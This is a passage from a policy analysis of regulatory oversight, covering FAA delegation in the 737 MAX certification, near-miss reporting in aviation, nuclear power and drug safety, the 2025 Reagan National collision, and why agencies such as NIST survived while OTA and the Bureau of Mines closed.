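Delegation grew partly because the industry was much larger than its regulator. In 2015 the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, according to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. About 80 organisations had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let them do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, and one aircraft maker approved about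 90 per cent of the design decisions on its own aircraft. Companies wanted more delegation so that they wouldn't have to wait for the FAA, and the FAA wanted it because certifying more aircraft brought in no extra money.

The audit found that the FAA was overseeing this work badly. Roughly half of the 123 problems that FAA staff found in audits of five companies were minor, such as paperwork errors. The FAA and one company took more than a year to resolve a problem with informal notes in a project folder. On the six FAA teams that the auditors examined, 70 of 159 inspectors and engineers had not completed the minimum number of inspections.

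One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 delegated employees and reviewed the work of nine. The auditors' statistician thought the sample should have been almost 60. If 40 of the 400 were doing poor work, nine random checks would miss all 40 about 38 per cent of the time, while 60 checks would miss them all about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Oversight was weakest at suppliers, which make parts for other manufacturers. Six companies had 411 delegated employees at suppliers' sites, and in fiscal 2014 the FAA reviewed 16 of them, or 4 per cent. All 16 worked for one company, and the FAA reviewed none of the 101 who worked abroad. These figures exclude delegated staff at the companies' own factories.

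### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

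Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. A system that looked new or dangerous could have led to a requirement for that training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces what people at Boeing knew about MCAS and how much of it reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
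|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic | Investigators found no evidence that any of the four delegated employees who knew about the test told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff decided to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training; a delegated employee agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the employee told the FAA |
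| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version that worked at low speed | Hours later, officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A delegated employee raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about pilots' ability to cope with repeated activations | The employee did not tell the FAA |

The 2012 test was important because federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to give the FAA the result, and the committee accepts that some failures to pass on information broke no rule.

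The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the faulty sensor set off MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported the warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved the aircraft. The next morning a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

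The FAA then ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moved by itself. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after regulators in China, Europe and Canada had done so.

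The MAX returned to service in the United States after about 20 months. Its revised software compares both sensors, normally acts only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training.

### What the inquiries found

The FAA had planned to review MCAS itself. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising the inspector general's timeline, reports that the agency handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. FAA engineers did not examine the system in detail until after the first crash, when some of them first saw how it fully worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that MCAS had not received a detailed review because Boeing had said early on that it would seldom activate.

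Handing review of a low-risk system back to Boeing was reasonable in principle, but the FAA based its view of the risk on what Boeing had said about an earlier, weaker version. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents describing its changes to the system.

In a second report in 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft designs, and the ODA did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the agency's Boeing office had 47 staff to oversee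 1,500 delegated employees. Twenty-five of the 47 were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 delegated employees.

The House committee's Democratic staff were harsher in their report, calling the FAA's conduct regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve Boeing instead of the public. They described FAA managers overruling their own specialists at Boeing's request, including in a dispute about lightning protection on the 787. They also cited Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated staff, in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, also cited in the report, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 per cent did not expect it to address safety concerns.

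Senate Commerce Committee staff, working under a Republican chairman, were also critical. They found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. They also thought FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

Regulatory capture explains the lightning dispute better than it explains MCAS. The FAA's specialists had objected to the 787 design and lost the argument, but they did not know enough about MCAS to object to it. More staff would have helped only if they had looked for information that Boeing had not volunteered. That would have been easier with more than 25 technical specialists and with managers willing to support them.

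In *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, Negroni uses the inspector general's charts to show that Boeing's share of the MAX's certification plans rose from about a third to nearly 90 per cent in three years. Weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that expanded delegation further, against the FAA's wishes.

### Changes since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a direct say in who serves in an ODA unit and required the agency to review new and critical design features before delegating them. Companies must disclose information about safety-critical systems and may not interfere with delegated employees. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the act allowed larger fines for unduly pressuring these employees.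 Boeing had recently agreed to pay $1.21m to settle two cases that included such allegations, a tiny sum for a company of its size.

The act addressed most of what had gone wrong with MCAS, but the FAA has been slow to finish some reforms. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still open. One is to update the agency's rule on how much of an old design a manufacturer can carry over into a new model.

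The next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The FAA then limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month.

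FAA staff, not delegated inspectors, had certified this aircraft a few months earlier, because the agency had taken over the final safety check on every new MAX in 2019. An inspector looking at the finished aircraft could not see that the bolts behind the cabin wall were missing. To catch the mistake, someone had to watch the repair or check its records.

The FAA used a similar argument when it began to return authority to Boeing. In 2022 it had also taken over the final checks on the 787 because of production problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and from September it let Boeing and government inspectors issue airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. This freed inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Inspectors and Boeing's staff reported similar findings over the following months, and on 20 July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue certificates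 for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. By then the agency had raised the production limit to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

Comparing the FAA's results with Boeing's in alternate weeks was a sensible test, though Boeing's staff knew about the comparison. The test also covered only the last step of production, and it showed little about whether Boeing's engineers would now tell the FAA about a flaw in a new design.

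### The case for delegation

Flying became much safer over decades in which the FAA was delegating certification work to approved manufacturers and designees. AIN notes that the inspector general, even in a critical 2021 report, credited the FAA with a long history of safety. This record shows that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but not how much delegation contributed to it. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over the same period, and there is no similar American aircraft industry without delegation to compare it with.

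In its reply to the 2015 audit, the FAA said that without the ODA programme, aircraft production and repairs "would be unacceptably delayed". In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn to do all the work itself. The agency was defending its own system, so its estimate is probably high. Even so, $1.8bn a year would have been only about $2 per passenger on US airlines. Finding 10,000 people with the right experience would have been much harder, since most of them already worked for the companies.

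Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft best. In 2015 one of Boeing's delegated employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the weakness that later contributed to both crashes. Delegation had arguably put a competent person in the right place, but that person worked for Boeing, and the concern stayed inside the company. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary supported keeping the delegation system, and the reform act later that year kept it.

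Governments could also delegate checks to private inspectors who are not the company's employees. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments set the safety outcomes AI developers must achieve and license private regulators to enforce them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for the work. Clark and Hadfield use the 737 MAX to illustrate the limits of relying on private checks, and discuss the risk of collusion between private regulators and developers. An outside inspector would have less to fear from Boeing's managers than a Boeing employee would, but would still want to keep Boeing's business. The government would also need people who could tell a strict inspector from a lenient one.

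### How much skill a regulator needs to keep

The FAA could probably have left most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing without harm. But it needed to recognise, without relying on Boeing's description, that MCAS was one of the few systems it should examine itself. The case does not show what ratio of government engineers to delegated ones is safe.

At a minimum, that takes senior engineers in each critical field who understand the product well enough to ask what happens when a part fails. For MCAS, they would have had to ask what the software did after a false sensor reading, and whether ordinary pilots could really respond in four seconds. They would also have needed access to a simulator and test pilots to check the answers. NRC reviewers can test a company's claims in a similar way, using the agency's accident models.

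The regulator also needs to know when a design changes after its staff have classified it as low risk. MCAS became more powerful in 2016, and the FAA should then have reconsidered its decision to delegate the system's review. A rule can require companies to report such changes, but someone at the agency has to understand why a change matters. Company employees who carry out delegated checks should be able to take a concern to that person without first asking their managers.

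Less specialised staff can do routine checks, but the agency needs enough of them to review a meaningful sample, including work at suppliers. The scarcest people are the senior engineers who decide what the agency must examine itself, and industry will pay the most to hire them. An agency that can offer only a few high salaries should probably offer them to these engineers.

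## Using near misses when disasters are rare

Even good engineers can only question weaknesses that somebody has noticed, and airline crashes in the United States are now too rare to reveal many. Near misses, events that could have become accidents, are much more common. They also give an agency some evidence of danger in years when politicians see none.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a private pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to a 1974 crash that exposed this failure to share warnings.

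The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. That August the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the system since 1976, with FAA money. A body that collected reports of AI incidents would face the same difficulty if it could also fine developers.

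The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. NASA stamps the strip of each form that bears the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Staff then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached. At least two analysts read each report, according to AOPA, and they can alert the FAA to an urgent hazard.

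The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, but it can learn about the same mistake in other ways, such as from radar. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, filed a report within ten days and had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover events that involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. This gives pilots a selfish reason to file, but about 42 per cent of reports involve no broken rule.

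By March 2012 NASA had received a million reports. The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

Voluntary reports can explain how a mistake happens, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens, because many people never file one. So the FAA also pools data from airlines through its Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. A contractor removes names and combines pilots' reports with radar tracks and data recorded on board aircraft. An airline can then compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing any single competitor's data. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to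 *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.

### The claimed 83 per cent cut in risk

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In 1997 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. An FAA analyst who took part described its method in AeroSafety World (2007). One group of experts reconstructed the chain of events in each accident, listed actions that might have broken the chain, and scored how well each would have worked. A second group removed actions that were too expensive, slow or impractical. For crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, the groups reduced 106 possible actions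 to eight projects. CAST studied accidents first and later added incidents, starting with near-collisions on runways.

To estimate the benefit, CAST's analysts went back to the past accidents and asked how much of the harm the projects would have prevented. In outline, the calculation is:

share of risk removed = Σ(*s* × *e*) ÷ Σ*s*

Here *s* is the severity of an accident and *e* is the estimated chance that the projects would have prevented it. Suppose one accident killed everyone on board (*s* = 1) and another killed half (*s* = 0.5). If the projects had an 80 per cent chance of preventing the first and a 20 per cent chance of preventing the second, they would have removed (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or 60 per cent, of the risk. CAST's estimate for 2007, which depends heavily on the experts' scores, was 73 per cent.

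The better-known figure comes from the following year, when the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* put the fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 at 83 per cent. NASA repeats the figure in its account of an aviation award that CAST won after the airlines' trade association nominated it. The starting point was presumably an average over earlier years. No passenger died in a crash of a scheduled US airline in 1998, so the fall cannot have been measured from that year alone.

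To measure fatality risk, CAST counts the 77 serious accidents between 1987 and 2000 as the equivalent of 43.9 aircraft lost with everyone on board, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. With about 118 million departures, that is one total loss for every 2.7 million flights. An 83 per cent cut would leave one for every 16 million, or fewer than one a year at 2007 traffic levels. With so few crashes, one more or one fewer can change the percentage reduction a lot.

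Flying did become much safer, but it is unclear how much CAST contributed. The team started work after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the accident rate would probably have fallen anyway. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. One of CAST's main projects was equipment that warns pilots of high ground, and the FAA made that equipment compulsory for airliners in the same period.

CAST also expressed its benefits in dollars, which is more useful in a budget negotiation. It estimated that its plan would cost $540m over 13 years and save more than $670m a year in accident costs. That estimate relies on the same scores.

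### Putting a probability on a near miss

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not do so in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake with a reactor at nearly full power.

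The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, tries to identify such events. Its staff use a computer model of the plant to calculate how close each one came to damaging the reactor core. They mark whatever failed as "failed" and leave everything else with its normal chance of failure. The result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

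Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator was already broken, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. Real models include many pumps, valves and possible human errors, and allow for one cause disabling both generators.

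Often a safety system is broken for months but nobody needs it. In that case, the NRC calculates the extra probability of core damage during that time:

extra probability = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

In April 2024, for example, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State. The NRC lists the fault as lasting 195 days, or 0.53 of a year, and rated it white, which means it added between 1 and 10 in a million to the probability of core damage. Dividing by 0.53 gives an increase in the yearly risk of between about 2 and 19 in a million while the fault lasted.

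The NRC calls a fault a precursor if the extra probability is at least 1 in 1,000,000. For events such as a loss of outside power, the threshold is the same or higher, depending on the plant. A probability of 1 in 1,000 or more makes either one a "significant" precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began.

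A common scale lets the agency compare a broken generator with a storm and add up small risks. A thousand events, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging a core, would amount to roughly a 1 per cent chance of one damaged core. That total is a better measure of the danger than the fact that no core melted, though it is only as accurate as the models behind it.

The calculation can also come too late. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC finished its analysis three years after the discovery and put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

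### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO also circulates warnings about faults, which the manufacturer had failed to do after 1977.

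INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It gives its ratings to chief executives in front of their peers, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this pressure works because a serious accident at one plant would threaten every other owner's business.

The threat of NRC action also helps INPO. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner made big changes only after the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but this means the public cannot check whether its inspectors are too lenient. It is also hard to tell how much INPO and the NRC each contributed to improvements since 1979, because both inspect the same plants.

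### Drug side effects and building failures

The FDA's closest equivalent to a near miss is a report of a side effect. Someone has already been harmed, but the agency may still be able to act before many others are. The FDA receives about two million reports a year, most of them through drug companies and the rest directly from patients and health workers. Analysts look for combinations of a drug and a side effect that appear unusually often. If 4 per cent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 per cent for other drugs, that fourfold difference is a reason to investigate.

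Many reports of harm do not prove that a drug is unusually dangerous, because they do not show how many people took it without trouble, and publicity can prompt a rush of reports. After the FDA approved the anti-clotting drug dabigatran in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. To learn whether bleeding was more common than with warfarin, the older treatment, it needed records of patients who took either drug, including those who did not bleed.

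Congress had told the FDA in 2007, after the withdrawal of Vioxx, to build such a system. Sentinel leaves medical and insurance records with the organisations that already hold them. The FDA sends each organisation the same program to run, and gets back totals instead of patients' files. An early version found no more bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin. A larger FDA study of older patients later found fewer brain haemorrhages with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and gut. Patients on the two drugs may differ in ways the records miss, so even a very large database can give a misleading answer.

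NIST learns mostly from disasters. A 2002 law, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets it send teams to investigate building failures that killed many people or could have killed many. The teams can demand evidence, but they do not assign blame, and courts may not use their reports in claims for damages. NIST's recommendations after the 2001 attacks led to changes in model building codes, including an extra staircase in very tall buildings. It also investigated the collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, which killed 98 people in 2021. These investigations show that NIST is useful after a disaster, but they provide little evidence of its usefulness in a year without one.

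### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4 along the Potomac, which passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see other aircraft and keep clear of them. That night the helicopter was above 200 feet, and its crew reported seeing the jet but had not correctly identified it.

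The NTSB gathered the earlier records of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
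| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The reports partly overlap. The figure of 15,214 also overstates the danger, because many of those crews could probably see each other and had permission to pass. The 85 closest radar encounters, about two a month, are harder to dismiss.

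The FAA had the radar data but did not use it to track such encounters before the crash. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and early counts conflicted with later ones, according to Price (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board. An automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, according to Homendy (2026) in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by the NTSB's chairwoman. The reviewers had looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, so they could pass a dangerous encounter if the helicopter crew had permission to keep clear of other aircraft by sight.

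One common indicator even made the airport look safer than average. For every 10,000 flights, airliners there received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid another aircraft, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

Some controllers had understood the danger without this data. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group at the airport's tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Homendy reports that group members could not recall higher-level managers explaining why they had not adopted the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used such markings only for traffic on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the route every year but could not show that it had.

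The protections for people who report problems had worked only partly. Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports. But a former specialist at the tower said that managers discouraged reports that made the tower "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

The danger is easier to see after a crash. The jet's operator and the pilots' and controllers' unions had not found an unusual collision risk at the airport in their data either. Still, the controllers had named the place, and the change they wanted was fairly easy to make. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts about six weeks after the crash.

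The NTSB's final report listed the FAA's failure to act on data and recommendations among the causes of the collision. It recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. A definition would help, but the FAA also had no threshold at which the number of encounters near the airport would have forced it to respond, whereas the NRC must inspect a plant more closely after a bad colour rating.

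### Whether near misses protect budgets

Near-miss reports have led to safer rules and procedures, but there is little evidence that they protect an agency's budget. No study seems to have compared agencies' appropriations with their near-miss figures, and the examples are mixed.

The most encouraging case began in early 2023, when airliners nearly collided on runways in New York and Austin. The FAA called a safety summit, and the close calls helped build support for a law in May 2024 that required more hiring of controllers and more runway-warning equipment. The same law allowed five more daily return flights at Reagan National, over the objections of local senators, who cited a recent near miss there. Congress provided much more money, $12.5bn for air traffic control, in July 2025, after a collision near Reagan National had killed 67 people and equipment failures had disrupted flights at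 Newark.

The NRC uses precursor analysis to help judge whether it is meeting its main safety objective, but the analysis did not prevent the cuts that began in the mid-2010s. A low count of serious precursors is as ambiguous as a low count of accidents, and the NRC has good reasons not to inspect some plants less to test whether inspections make a difference.

Near-miss programmes also need their own funding. US defence policy required the Army to analyse routine flight data from its aircraft. That analysis could have shown how often its helicopters flew too high near Washington. An Army official told the NTSB that the Army had asked for money to do this and the Defense Department had declined to provide it.

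## Agencies that changed their mission and agencies that closed

An agency can take on different work when its original work no longer attracts funding. NIST has done this several times in 125 years. Three other federal bodies with technical staff did not survive. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and closed the Bureau of Mines in 1996.

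### NIST's changes of mission

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, began with weights, measures and electrical units. In the First World War the armed forces needed help with aircraft engines and could no longer buy optical glass from Germany, so the bureau worked out how to make the glass. In 1939 President Roosevelt asked the bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, to lead the government's first committee on uranium. During the Second World War its engineers designed radio fuses that set off bombs and rockets close to their targets.

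The weapons work continued after 1945, and by the early 1950s the armed forces and other agencies were paying for most of what the bureau did. It kept calibrating instruments, but its research on measurement suffered. In 1953 a committee of outside scientists and engineers advised the government to strengthen that research and move the weapons projects to the Defense Department. Nearly 2,000 people, more than a third of the staff, moved with the projects.

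The next big change came in 1988, when American manufacturers were losing ground to Japan. Congress gave the agency a new name, NIST, and two new programmes. The Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of companies' riskier research, and a network of centres, now the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, advised small manufacturers. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina was their main supporter. NIST's laboratories carried on as before, but by 1995 the grants to companies had grown to more than $300m a year, which was more than Congress gave the laboratories.

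The grants made NIST a target for Republicans, many of whom saw the grants as subsidies for companies that did not need the money. After winning both houses of Congress in 1994, Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent. The department survived, which Lewis cites as evidence that agencies are hard to close, but Congress cut the grants by about a third the following year. It ended the programme in 2007, and a smaller successor received its last funding in 2011.

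NIST's work on computer security attracted less opposition. Congress made the bureau responsible for federal computer standards in 1965, and in 1977 the bureau published an encryption standard that banks also adopted. A 1987 law put the bureau in charge of security standards for civilian agencies' unclassified computers, a job the National Security Agency (NSA) also wanted. In 2013 President Obama asked NIST for a voluntary cybersecurity framework for businesses such as banks and power companies.

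NIST lost some trust through its work on cryptography, for which it relied on the NSA's expertise. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had published in 2006. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Companies can ignore NIST's advice, so its influence depends heavily on their believing that it is honest.

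AI was a smaller step, because NIST had been testing companies' face-recognition software since the early 2000s. A 2019 executive order directed it to plan the government's work on AI standards, and a January 2021 law required it to write a framework for managing AI risks. The AI centre followed in 2023. The older measurement work continues with fewer staff, and the 2027 budget request would increase funding for AI while cutting measurement research. AI work could weaken the laboratories much as weapons work did before 1953.

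Most of the lasting programmes NIST added relied on a skill it already had, careful testing by people with no stake in the result. The programme that required it to choose which companies deserved grants did not use that skill, and it ended. The manufacturing centres also have little to do with measurement, but they have lasted, probably because they have local support.

### The Bureau of Mines

In December 1907 an explosion at a coal mine in Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 350 people. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after this and other disasters, as E&E News recounts in *Trump wants mining. Federal mine safety workers are on the chopping block*. The bureau studied explosions and rescue methods and helped the industry find better ways to extract and process minerals. In 1941 Congress gave the bureau's staff the power to inspect coal mines, and it strengthened their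 powers after later disasters.

In 1973 the Interior Department moved mine inspection from the Bureau of Mines to a separate agency, because critics thought that a body promoting mining should not also police it. Mine inspectors now work for the Labor Department. The bureau kept its research and mineral statistics, but mines did not need either to operate.

Lewis describes how Republicans, having promised to shrink government, targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey. Only the Survey survived intact, and it absorbed most of the Biological Service. State governments, builders and emergency planners relied on the Survey for maps, river levels and earthquake monitoring, which probably helped it survive. Critics of the Bureau of Mines thought mining companies could pay for much of its research.

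Congress voted to close the bureau in September 1995. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior, almost $100m, or 66 per cent, of its programmes ended. Around 1,000 employees lost their jobs. The Geological Survey took over the statistics. Mine operators and the miners' union wanted the safety research to continue. It went first to the Energy Department and then, in October 1996, to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which received 413 posts, 336 in Pittsburgh and 77 in Spokane.

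So Congress closed the agency but kept the research most closely connected with the disasters of 1907. The transferred researchers later faced dismissal under the second Trump administration, and one of them complained to E&E News that the government was promising to fund their work in full while firing everyone who did it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's experts for advice about science. The office explained the likely effects of new technologies and laid out options without recommending one. By 1995 it had a budget of $22m and 190 employees, and produced around 50 publications a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Six members of each house oversaw it, with the parties equally represented.

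Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment mainly complained that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, notes that members of Congress had raised this objection before the office existed. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records two other complaints. Reports could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before they were finished. Some conservatives also thought the office was biased, especially after its sceptical work on President Reagan's proposed missile shield.

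The immediate reason for closing OTA was to save money. AIP (1995) reported that June that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200m from Congress's own $2.4bn budget. Closing OTA would provide 11 per cent of that saving, although the agency made up less than 1 per cent of the budget.

OTA had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, proposed moving a smaller version of it into the Congressional Research Service. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House voted for the move, with $15m to pay for it. The research service's history says the amendment failed, but quotes a Senate report that records its adoption. The Senate's appropriations committee thought the merger would harm the research service, and the final law did not include it. Hollings, NIST's patron, tried to save the office in the Senate and lost 54 to 45.

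Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other bodies could do the same work. One of those bodies was the General Accounting Office (GAO), which was facing deep cuts itself. Its head told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taking on OTA's responsibilities was "not too feasible".

OTA's staff dispersed, and for several years no other part of Congress assessed technology systematically. GAO began a pilot in 2002 and had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it opened a new science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to the cap of 143 that Congress had set on OTA's staff, excluding contractors. GAO's expansion suggests that Congress still needed the advice, though GAO may provide it in a better form.

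OTA also shows that an agency can close for lack of an appropriation even when its statute remains in force. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so in 2020 the office still had a legal structure, duties and powers, though it had no employees. In 2019 the House had voted to give it $6m, but the final budget included nothing for it.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was vulnerable partly because it worked mostly for committee chairs, and the 1994 election replaced nearly all of them at once. Bob Filner, a former Democratic congressman, said that Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA lacked political support, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group CSRL.

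### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 to 1978 an airline needed the federal government's permission to fly between states. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) and its short-lived predecessor decided which airlines could serve each route and approved their fares. The board had five members, a staff of about 800 and, in the late 1970s, a budget of $22m, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The FAA had been responsible for safety since 1958.

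The board protected established airlines from competition. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas followed the FAA's safety rules but were outside the board's control, and they often charged less. The economist Theodore Keeler had used one of them, Pacific Southwest, to estimate what fares would be elsewhere with less regulation. GAO checked and extended his work in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, published in 1977. It estimated that from 1969 to 1974 actual fares were 22 to 52 per cent too high, depending on the year, and that passengers could have saved $1.4bn to $1.8bn annually.

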